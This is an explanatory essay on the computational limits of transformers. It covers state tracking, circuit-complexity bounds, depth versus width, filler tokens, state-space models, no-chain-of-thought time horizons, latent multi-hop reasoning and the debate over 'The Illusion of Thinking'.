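Tracking cups matters because many other tasks contain the same problem. Merrill and colleagues give the examples of five people trading coins and a line of Python that swaps two entries of a list. They also encoded shuffles in chess. A rook and four queens stand side by side, and twelve legal moves exchange two of them while a white piece steps back and forth. A model that could follow every possible chess game could therefore also track cups. The proof, however, requires moves written as a starting square and a target square. The usual notation, which also names the piece, may be easier to follow.

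All of these are cases of state tracking with a finite number of states, which theorists study as regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognise by reading from left to right. The cups correspond to a machine with 120 states. In any such machine, each symbol acts as a function from the old state to the new one, and two such functions combine into one, just as two shuffles do. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses shuffles as its test problem because every other task of this family can be converted into tracking five or more objects.

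Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. If each link stands for "A implies B", this is the question of whether a conclusion follows from a premise through a chain of steps. It has a doubling method as well. Let B₀(i, j) be true if points i and j are identical or directly linked. Then each round computes

Bᵣ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some point k, both Bᵣ(i, k) and Bᵣ(k, j) are true.

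After r rounds the table covers all paths of up to 2ʳ links, so a graph with n points needs about log₂(n) rounds. If a standard conjecture holds, a transformer of constant depth can't solve this problem for graphs of every size.

Yehudai and colleagues study questions with a tree structure, such as "Among all U.S. states, which one's highest mountain has the lowest elevation?" The model can find all 50 states' highest mountains in parallel, but it must find them before it can compare their elevations. They prove that L − 1 layers are enough for any question with L levels of nesting, however many separate facts it involves, provided the input marks the tree's structure. No constant number of layers is enough for all such questions unless TC0 = NC1.

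### How much depth is enough?

A transformer with a constant number of layers can't solve these problems, but one whose number of layers grows slowly with input length can. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves this for a looped transformer. For regular languages, the model runs a block of eight layers once for each round of pairing and needs nine more layers. The same weights work for strings of any length. For connectivity, the model needs 18 layers plus two for each round.

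Widening the model is a poor substitute, because a constant-depth transformer remains in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially in n. Assuming the usual conjectures, the width would have to grow faster than every polynomial to solve either problem.

The theorem also applies to ordinary models, since one can write out the loop as separate layers. When each layer can have its own weights, the layers no longer have to work out which round they are in, and recognising a regular language takes

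4·⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Each doubling of the string thus costs four layers, compared with eight in the looped version. Each doubling of a graph costs two.

Merrill and Sabharwal use these formulas to estimate what existing depths could cover. The estimates in their introduction differ from those that follow from their own corollaries:

| Depth | Strings, as stated | Strings, by the corollary | Graph points, as stated | Graph points, by the corollary |
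|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | 107 | 54 | 128 | 64 |
| 80 layers | 440,000 | 220,000 | 2.1 billion | 1.1 billion |

The differences come from rounding. With 32 layers, the formula for strings allows six full rounds, which cover 64 symbols. The figure of 107 wrongly includes three quarters of a seventh round. The corollary underestimates because it allows for the worst possible rounding. For graphs, seven rounds fit exactly into 32 layers, so 128 is correct. With 80 layers, the exact values are about 262,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points.

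The figure for graphs is much less practical than it looks, because the construction needs n² tokens to describe a graph with n points and another n³ blank tokens as working space. A graph with 128 points takes more than two million tokens, and one with 2.1 billion points would take about 10²⁸. A million-token context fits a graph of only about 100 points. The construction also needs some attention heads that can attend to later positions, which ordinary language models don't have.

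By the same formula for strings, the 40 layers of V4.1-Flash would cover 256 symbols and the 61 layers of V4-Pro about 16,000, although both models accept around a million tokens. These numbers are not upper limits, since a better arrangement of the layers might cover more. They also ignore width, and a machine with many states would need very wide layers because the lookup table grows with the square of the number of possible state changes.

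Even a transformer whose depth grows with log n cannot solve linear equations exactly or evaluate an arbitrary circuit, unless another widely held conjecture is false.

### What training finds

The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on a version of the cup problem that is just as hard in theory but uses only the 60 shuffles that consist of an even number of swaps. At every position, the network had to give the combined effect of all shuffles so far. The researchers recorded the last position at which it was at least 95% accurate, taking the best of several runs.

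With between 6 and 24 layers, the results fit the line

layers = 4.8·log₂(n) − 15.8

quite well (r² = 0.93). A doubling of the list thus costs about five layers, close to the four of the theoretical construction. In absolute terms the trained networks did much better than the construction. The line puts a 24-layer network at about 310 shuffles, where the construction would manage only 16. Perhaps the wide layers simply memorise the results for short runs of shuffles, so that the first few doublings cost very little.

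Adding width helped much less than adding depth. In six-layer networks with vectors of 128 to 1,024 entries, each doubling of the width let the network track only about seven more shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need vectors with around 840,000 entries to track 100 shuffles, whereas about 16 layers would be enough at the ordinary width of 512. A rough explanation is that a table for k shuffles at once has 60ᵏ entries, so each additional shuffle multiplies its size by 60. The width trend is based on only four widths and very short lists, so the 840,000 figure is only illustrative.

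Networks that started on long lists failed to learn, so the researchers began with lists of two shuffles and repeatedly doubled the length.

### Blank tokens add room but no rounds

Adding filler tokens before the answer lets a model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't add sequential steps. Each filler token adds a vector in every layer, as any longer context does, but carries no results back to the first layer.

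A polynomial number of filler tokens adds polynomially many gates to the circuit without increasing its depth. TC0 already allows any polynomial number of gates, so the padded transformer remains within it. The width theorem in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* explicitly covers this case.

Padding can still help when a problem lies within TC0 but a particular model has too few positions to solve it. The construction for graph connectivity uses both padding and depth, with each blank token checking one combination of two end points and a midpoint. Intermediate steps that the model writes itself differ from padding because those tokens feed results back into the model.

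### Recurrence without the benefit

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba process text with a recurrence, so it is natural to expect them to escape the limit. Each layer updates a state h according to

hᵢ = Aᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the input at position i and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices. This resembles the recurrent network of van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, but without the function f around the right-hand side. That difference is important, because without f the state at position i is simply a sum over the earlier inputs, each multiplied by a product of matrices. Hardware can compute the whole sum in parallel, which is what makes these models quick to train.

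Merrill and colleagues proved that threshold circuits of constant depth (TC0) can do the same. In S4 every Aᵢ is the same matrix, so the products are its powers, which TC0 circuits can compute. In Mamba the matrix changes with the input but is diagonal, so each entry of the state is multiplied by its own number. The products are then ordinary products of numbers, which TC0 circuits can also compute. Diagonal matrices are unsuited to cups because they give the same product in any order, whereas the order of the shuffles matters.

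Putting a function such as f back into every update removes the limit. This gives an ordinary recurrent network, which can track the cups with a single layer but is harder to train in parallel. Letting the input determine a full matrix also removes the limit. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that a linear recurrent network can then track n objects with a state of n − 1 numbers, so four numbers are enough for the five cups. If the shuffles are uncertain, fully describing where the cups might be takes a probability for each of the 120 possible orders.

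In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, one layer of either kind learned to track lists of every length tested, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists grew. Models with full matrices can still be trained in parallel by multiplying the matrices in pairs over about log₂(n) rounds. In 2024 the researchers left open whether such models would work well as large language models.

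### Typical inputs and learnable solutions

All these impossibility results concern exact answers to every input, however long. Yuan and colleagues distinguish a model's average error from its worst error, and a model with a tiny average error can still fail badly on a few inputs. Circuit bounds rule out a model that is always right, but they don't determine how often a model will fail on the inputs it receives in practice.

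Tracking random shuffles is hard even in the average case. If each shuffle is equally likely to be any of the 120, a model that ignores just one of them can only guess the final order, because every order is equally likely. Ordinary text is usually easier. A model can often tell where someone's keys are by finding the last sentence that mentions them, which attention can do in one layer. Merrill and colleagues note that Kim and Schuster's well-known test of whether language models can follow objects through a story is not NC1-complete in its original format, but a small change to the format makes it so.

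The bounds can also make a transformer look more capable than it is. Merrill and colleagues tested a second set of 60 operations, for which order matters but constant-depth TC0 circuits can compute the result. The transformers still needed more layers for longer lists. The experiment doesn't show whether transformers of practical width can't express the shallow solution or whether they can but training doesn't find it.

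## How much can current models work out without writing steps down?

Circuit bounds don't settle how well a large trained model can answer questions of ordinary length. One way to measure this is to have the model answer without writing intermediate steps, then look at how long people need for the questions it gets right. Ward, Gould and Woodruff did this with 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (CoT stands for chain of thought). They estimate that, without intermediate steps, GPT-5.5 can correctly answer about half of the questions that take a person three minutes.

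### Forcing an immediate answer

The study's 43 benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and some safety-related skills. The prompts forbid reasoning, and the software restricts the output to a set format. If the answer is a single token, the model has to do all its computation within the layers of one forward pass.

This restriction is weaker for longer answers. For example, a model writing a program can read each line before it writes the next, and may use the code as a scratchpad. The main trend therefore excludes long answers and tasks with many tool calls, although including them hardly changes the growth rate.

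The ban on written reasoning may also put some models at a disadvantage, because developers train them to write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

### From scores to minutes

The "time horizon" comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled people on software tasks, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted the curve

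p = σ(β · (log h − log t)).

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time people take to do the task. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero, so a model succeeds half the time on tasks with t = h. This h, the model's 50% time horizon, measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model runs.

The other fitted number, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success is four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86 (with natural logarithms), and a model with that curve would still complete 12% of tasks ten times longer than its 50% horizon. If GPT-5.5's curve is similar, it immediately answers some questions that take people half an hour and fails on many that take them 30 seconds.

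Ward and colleagues use the same formula, with the time a person needs when they have a calculator, pencil and paper. They used existing measurements of this time for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real times and asked it to estimate the missing ones. They report that the growth rate stays roughly the same if they use only measured times.

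Measured times also depend on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some of METR's own programming issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. This kind of error shifts every model's horizon in the same direction, so the growth rate is more trustworthy than the three-minute estimate.

As a check, Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by the length of the shortest successful chain of thought from eight runs of o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens. That doesn't mean GPT-5.5 fits 1,500 sequential steps into one pass, because written reasoning includes a lot of restating and checking, and a larger model may know things that o3-mini has to derive.

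### A doubling every year

| | Doubling time | 95% interval | Best horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answers, in human time | 373 days | 167–691 | about 3 minutes (GPT-5.5) |
| Immediate answers, in o3-mini tokens | 437 days | 341–571 | about 1,500 tokens (GPT-5.5) |
| Software tasks with written reasoning and tools | 207 days | 166–240 | about 110 minutes (o3, 2025) |

The first two rows come from Ward and colleagues and the last from Kwa and colleagues. Within individual domains, the time horizon for immediate answers doubles every 246 to 387 days. If the overall trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

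Ward and colleagues write that horizons grow about twice as fast with written reasoning as without it, using a doubling time of 182 days that they attribute to Kwa's team. The current version of the Kwa paper gives 207 days, which lowers the ratio to 1.8. Either way, the intervals overlap too much for these figures alone to show that the two trends differ.

The timing is better evidence, because both horizons grew at a similar rate until GPT-4, and the one with written reasoning grew faster after that. Ward's team concludes that most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from reasoning that models write out. The comparison is still rough, because one trend is based on short questions and the other on software projects, where a model can also run its code and correct its mistakes.

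### Chaining facts

Two-step questions test more directly whether a model can use one result to obtain the next within a single pass, which an average over 43 benchmarks doesn't show. An example is "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" Researchers call the intermediate answer, here John Lennon, the bridge.

Early results were discouraging. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", so that no model could have seen the answers before. They trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the individual facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer. On the other 243 pairs, the models knew the individual facts and could usually combine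 them when they wrote out the steps, but their answers without written steps were no better than chance.

The order in which the layers store the two facts doesn't seem to explain the failure. If the second fact is stored in a lower layer than the first, the model finds the bridge too late to look up the second fact. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second into higher ones, and accuracy stayed close to chance.

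The models did succeed in some easier conditions. They could combine two invented facts that had appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt, and they could combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name Scala's creator immediately. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, compared with 65% when asked only for the second fact.

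Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, offers an explanation for much of this pattern. Training a model on "she is a citizen of Japan" teaches it to produce the word "Japan" in its upper layers. But the model looks up the country's head of state using the bridge's vector in the middle layers, which still resembles her old country. After ordinary training or any of several alternatives, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 correctly answered only 21–28% of two-step questions that began with a new fact. Shi then replaced the bridge's vector at a middle layer with the one the model normally has when it reads "Japan". This raised accuracy to about 55%, slightly above the original model's 51% on facts it already knew.

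A training method that directly targets this middle-layer vector reached 63% accuracy. The number of layers was the same throughout, so the earlier failure came from difficulty in learning the task rather than from too few layers. This is encouraging for transformers, although more than a third of these very simple chains remained unsolved even in the best case.

Models can also fail when both facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The test gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked a question that required combining two of the statements. The largest transformers answered about 50% correctly, compared with 33% for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of background text were added to the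 prompt.

These transformers have 32 layers, which should be plenty for two lookups, so depth is again unlikely to be the cause. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of reasoning over a given text from early in training. The result also covers only fairly small models with no further training after the first stage, and Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 times as much text.

Frontier models can manage longer chains, but not reliably. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a test by Ryan Greenblatt in which Gemini 3 Pro, when answering immediately, got 18% of questions that combine three facts right. With 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3 …") before the answer, it got 34% right.

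### What dots can do

Filler tokens, such as counting or rows of dots, add room for parallel work but no sequential steps. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) shows how this helps with a task in which the model must decide whether any three short digit strings in a list add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. Attention compares positions in pairs, so checking every group of three is difficult for a small network.

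With filler, the model can use each dot to add one pair of strings from the list. In the next layer, it checks at each dot whether a third string cancels the sum, and the answer position then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters solved the task perfectly with dots but failed on longer lists without them, even after five times as many training steps.

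The network learned to use the dots only because its training data included written solutions that split the problem into independent pairs. Solutions in which each step depended on the one before did not teach it to do this. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, scored no higher on common benchmarks when given filler. The forum post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* says it would be surprising if a language model learned a general method of this kind by accident.

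Some later models seem to have learned at least part of one. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models that had no special training with filler:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact (Mozart's age at death plus 93) | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two facts (atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give the last letter of a capital's name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
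| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters in order all worked about equally well. Large models don't always benefit, though. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time (2025)* reports gains of up to 12.4 points on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and smaller models tended to gain the most.

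Brauer and colleagues examined the dots by applying the model's final matrix to vectors from lower layers, which shows the tokens those vectors would make most likely. When DeepSeek V3 added numbers from two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the top layers, just before the answer. In the examples the model got wrong, both numbers appeared but the sum did not.

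Filler tokens produced a large gain on equations even though each value in the chain depends on the previous one. The intermediate values appeared at the same relative depths as in a pass without filler, but were spread over more positions. A reply to *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* suggests that a step too large for three layers at one position might fit if the work is split across many positions, which would leave more layers for the rest of the chain.

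Filler has to come after the question, since a position can attend only to earlier text. The same restriction probably explains why a simpler trick, giving the model the whole prompt twice, also helps. Every position in the second copy can attend to the entire question. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs (2025)* reports significant gains in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark, and no significant losses. On one artificial task, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97%. Repetition adds no layers, so a low score on immediate answers doesn't necessarily mean the model has too few of them.

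### Recall or computation?

A model can also answer immediately because it has memorised the answer. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their horizon is an imperfect measure of reasoning because some of their benchmarks test factual recall. Memorisation could distort the horizon's growth rate as well as its level, because newer models have usually been trained on more text, which is more likely to include published questions.

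Memorised answers are a particular problem for questions about real people and places. According to earlier work cited by Balesni and colleagues, they explain much, but not all, of the success on two-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro's 18% score on questions that combine three facts may therefore include some questions whose answers appeared in a single training document.

The equations are much harder to explain in this way. They use random numbers and meaningless variable names, so the answers are unlikely to be in any training text, yet DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of them without filler. Brauer and colleagues also took the keys and values that the model had computed at the dots for one problem and inserted them into another. The first problem's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, although the model gave that answer only 6% of the time. So multi-step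 computation does happen inside a pass, but it is unknown how much of GPT-5.5's three minutes consists of it.

### Scale and depth

Making a transformer larger adds depth slowly. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper limits on the number of elementary operations that must happen in sequence during one pass of Google's Gemma 3 models. An addition or multiplication of two numbers counts as one operation, and a sum of n numbers, added in pairs, as log₂(n). The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, has a limit of 4,490. The largest, with 27 billion, has a limit of

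11,322 + 20 · log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the context. At its maximum context this comes to 11,662. A model 27 times larger thus has only 2.6 times the sequential depth, and even a very long context contributes just 340 operations. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth (2026)* likewise expects a related measure to grow slowly as standard transformers get larger.

Since 2019, the horizon for immediate answers has probably grown mostly through changes other than added depth, such as more stored knowledge, wider layers that do more at each step, and better training. If depth alone explained the growth, with the number of layers doubling each time the horizon doubled, models would need over a hundred times as many layers as in 2019. OpenAI doesn't publish the depth of GPT-5.5, but DeepSeek's latest models have fewer layers than GPT-3.

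How far this can continue depends on the problem. If a model can combine steps in pairs, as with the shuffled cups, each doubling of the problem's length requires only a few extra layers, and scaling can plausibly keep up. If every step depends on the result of the one before, doubling the length requires doubling the depth. The horizon is measured by how long problems take humans, which doesn't separate the two kinds, so it could keep doubling every year with hardly any progress on the second kind.

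Even if the trend holds, models can handle longer tasks sooner by writing steps down. The trend projects a time horizon of 25 minutes for immediate answers in 2030. In 2025, o3 had already reached more than four times that on software tasks where it could reason in writing and use tools.

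## Does writing out intermediate steps remove the limit?

A transformer's design doesn't limit how many tokens it produces. Each token it writes carries a result back to the bottom layer, and the next pass can use every layer to build on that result.

Suppose a model has read a list of 1,000 shuffles of five cups and now writes the order of the cups after each shuffle. In the first pass, it finds the first shuffle in its context and applies it to the starting order. The top layer turns the result into a token, which becomes input to the second pass, where the model applies the second shuffle. Each pass does at most one table lookup, so the same few layers are enough for a list of any length. (There are only 120 possible orders, so each can be stored in seven bits, which easily fit into a token.) Writing every order is slower than combining shuffles in pairs, because it takes 1,000 passes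 instead of ten rounds, and each pass has to wait for the one before.

The model also has to find the right shuffle each time, such as number 57 after it has written 56 orders. A transformer can count by averaging over earlier positions, but this gives the count divided by the current position, so the same count appears as different fractions in different places. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, get around this with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales vectors to a fixed length. For a count x at position i, they rescale the vector

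(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i)

to length 1. Dividing every entry by i doesn't change the vector's direction, so the rescaled vector depends only on x. Two such vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 if their counts are equal and less than 1 otherwise, which lets attention pick out the matching position.

### What a given number of steps can do

The same technique lets a transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one at a time. Each token records the symbol the machine just wrote and the direction it moved. From these records, attention can compute the machine's position on the tape and the symbol it last wrote there. A transformer can therefore simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens.

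Merrill and Sabharwal also prove limits in the other direction. An ordinary program can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens using memory proportional to t + log n, where n is the length of the input, or in a time of roughly t² + n². Together, the results form a ladder (the step counts ignore constant factors):

| Written steps | With n = 1,000 | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
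| log n | 10 | Only problems in L |
| n | 1,000 | All regular languages, including the cups |
| n² | 1 million | Also connectivity in directed graphs |
| Any polynomial in n | – | Exactly the problems in P |

L is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to log n, which is enough for a few pointers into the input. It probably doesn't include directed graph connectivity or solving systems of linear equations, so a logarithmic number of steps is unlikely to help with either. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find any concrete reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help with.

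By contrast, their later paper *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that letting the number of layers grow with log n is enough for both cups and connectivity. An extra round through the layers updates the vectors at every position, whereas an extra written token adds only about 17 bits at one position.

With a polynomial number of intermediate steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, they can carry out any computation, a property called Turing completeness.

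The positive results assume an idealised transformer. Each attention head must give equal weight to one or more positions and none to the rest, and a position may attend to earlier positions but not to itself. The layers must be able to normalise selected parts of a vector separately. Numerical precision must grow with the logarithm of the total length, and the model must be able to attend to everything it has written. The upper limits hold without the special attention and normalisation. As in the previous results, the claim that a linear number of steps adds power assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ.

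### Simulating any computer

Real models have a limited context, so they can't attend to an endless chain of steps. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, avoid this problem by changing how the model reads its text, so that the text can be longer than the context window. In each pass, the model sees only the symbols in the window and adds its output to the end of the text, and the window moves forward by one symbol. The text then works as a circular queue that can store any amount of data.

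Such a system follows fixed rules that map the symbols in the window to an output. Schuurmans and colleagues translated a small universal Turing machine, which can run any program, into 2,027 such rules. Each rule reads two symbols and outputs one or two. They then wrote a single prompt that led Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to apply all 2,027 rules correctly when the software always picked the most probable token. They conclude that the prompted model is a general-purpose computer.

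The test is unusually thorough because the 2,027 rules cover every situation the simulated machine can meet. But the system would be just as universal with a printed table of the rules in place of Gemini, because its power comes from the loop and the unlimited text, and the model only provides a reliable lookup. The result rules out the claim that a transformer with fixed weights can never carry out some computable procedures, but it is hardly evidence that the model reasons well.

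### Speed, reliability and training

Universality doesn't imply efficiency. In the queue, reaching a distant symbol means passing every symbol in between. Ordinary chains of thought don't have this problem, but each token still requires a full pass through the model. An algorithm that needs n² steps would take a million tokens for an input of 1,000 tokens and 100 million for an input of 10,000. Merrill and Sabharwal call a polynomial number of passes through a large model "likely intractable in practice".

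Problems with a large state require even more computation because each token carries little information. Specifying the order of a 52-card deck takes 226 bits, or at least 14 tokens. A model can write fewer tokens by recording only what has changed and looking up the rest in earlier text, but it then uses up layers reconstructing the current state from scattered pieces.

Reliability is a separate problem, because errors accumulate over a long chain. If every step is correct with probability p, errors are independent and the model never corrects them, it completes H steps with probability pᴴ. The length it can complete with success rate s is then

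H = ln s / ln p.

If a model is equally accurate at every step and never corrects a mistake, 99% accuracy per step lets it complete a 69-step task about half the time. For the same success rate, the task can be 693 steps long at 99.9% accuracy and about 6,900 at 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. Its experiments also show that these assumptions are too simple, since accuracy per step changes over a long task and models sometimes correct themselves.

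Universality also doesn't guarantee that training will find a useful procedure. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to identify which of two points in a graph is connected to a starting point. Some models learned to write only the shortest path, and others a full search, including the dead ends. Models that learned from very short chains did barely better than guessing. To write the shortest path, a model has to select the correct turn before it has explored any of them, so it has to do most of the computation in a single pass.

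### One long chain or many short ones

A developer with enough compute for a million tokens could generate one long chain, or generate a thousand short ones and take a majority vote. The short chains can run in parallel, and they need less compute per token because attention covers less text.

For some problems, though, no realistic number of short chains is enough. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that one chain of polynomial length can always solve their graph problem. They also prove that, if TC0 doesn't contain all of L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than chance. A transformer that writes a constant number of tokens stays within TC0, and a majority gate can count the votes, so the whole procedure stays within TC0 too.

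Their stronger result explains the paper's subtitle, *A Long Chain-of-Thought Can Be Worth Exponentially Many Short Ones*. If a traveller at each of d junctions must choose between a short road and one twice as long, without knowing which is which, the total distance will usually be close to 1.5 times the shortest route. A chain of thought with room for only 90% of that distance will finish only if it guesses right unusually often, which becomes exponentially less likely as d grows. With 1,000 junctions, the paper's formulas imply that a single chain of this length beats coin-flipping by at most 0.06 percentage points, so a majority vote would need around 150,000 chains to be right two thirds of the time. One chain about 1.6 times as long would succeed more than 99% of the time.

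This proof assumes that each written step can only look up the neighbours of a point the model has already found. That is a plausible simplification, but a transformer with enough layers can look several links ahead in one pass. Experiments support the general pattern. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested small trained transformers and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, and in both cases found chain lengths at which shortening the chains slightly required many more chains to compensate.

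### Where written steps help in practice

An early meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, covering more than 100 papers and 20 datasets, found that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, 95% of the gain came from items where the question or response contained an equals sign.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested whether the benefit depends on how many sequential steps a problem needs. He gave three open models questions from five benchmarks, with room for either a short answer (usually 32 tokens) or 2,048 tokens of reasoning. GSM8K contains school word problems that take two to eight steps, MATH contains competition problems, ARC-Challenge contains science questions, and HumanEval asks for short Python functions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without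 and with written reasoning:

| | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23 → 91 | 17 → 84 | 74 → 79 | 91 → 91 | 74 → 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 → 74 | 5 → 63 | 69 → 71 | 82 → 86 | 52 → 61 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40 → 94 | 32 → 87 | 82 → 84 | 95 → 95 | 62 → 85 |

Written reasoning raised accuracy in mathematics by at least 53 percentage points in every case, but by at most five on the two tests of mostly factual knowledge. Within benchmarks, accuracy without written reasoning also fell as questions needed more sequential steps, while accuracy with it stayed roughly constant.

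The study is less successful at linking these gains to complexity theory. Kurtulush treats the mathematics benchmarks as P-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems in P. But the term applies to problems that can grow without limit, and 28 layers could in principle be enough for an eight-step word problem. He also calculates that the unconditional limit on layers proved by Chen and colleagues, which inspired his study, applies to these models only if the prompt has more than 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. The low scores therefore show what these models have learned to do in one pass, which is much less than their layers might allow. The high scores on ARC-Challenge could also be due to memorised questions.

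Written reasoning might help because of what the tokens contain or because more tokens mean more computation. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to separate these two explanations. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times, and paired short solutions with others that followed the same plan but were at least 1.5 times as long. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the longer solutions were no more accurate for most reasoning models (average difference −0.5 points), but a family of models derived from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.9 points. Where longer solutions did better, the extra text tended to contain checks of earlier steps. Restating or elaborating on those steps made no difference.

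In a second experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote solutions in shorter and longer forms, keeping the same calculations but hiding the numbers. The longer versions usually helped, typically by one to four points, but replacing the extra text with filler of the same length removed the benefit. This fits the account that written tokens carry results, since extra passes help little if the tokens between them contain nothing new. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) suggests that the content matters more when a problem needs more sequential computation than one pass can provide.

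### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the best-known evidence that written reasoning has a limit of its own. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and rearranging blocks.

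On small puzzles, models without written reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, and giving the reasoning models the algorithm didn't help. Near that point they also started writing less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

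Opinions divided quickly. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* presented the results as further evidence that reasoning models fail outside their training distribution, while *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a forum post, argued that the paper had neglected more mundane explanations. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised three specific objections:

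- **Length.** Each move takes about ten tokens, so the limit of 64,000 tokens allows for only 12 disks. Some models said that they were stopping early to keep the answer short.
- **Impossible puzzles.** River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the test counted these cases as failures.
- **Format.** When asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

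The second objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. The first explains little because, as Lawsen acknowledges, models failed well below 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move usually came at around move 40 of 255, long before length could be a problem. The third objection shows that models can produce the algorithm, but they may have memorised it, since solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online. Lawsen also ran too few trials to draw firm conclusions.

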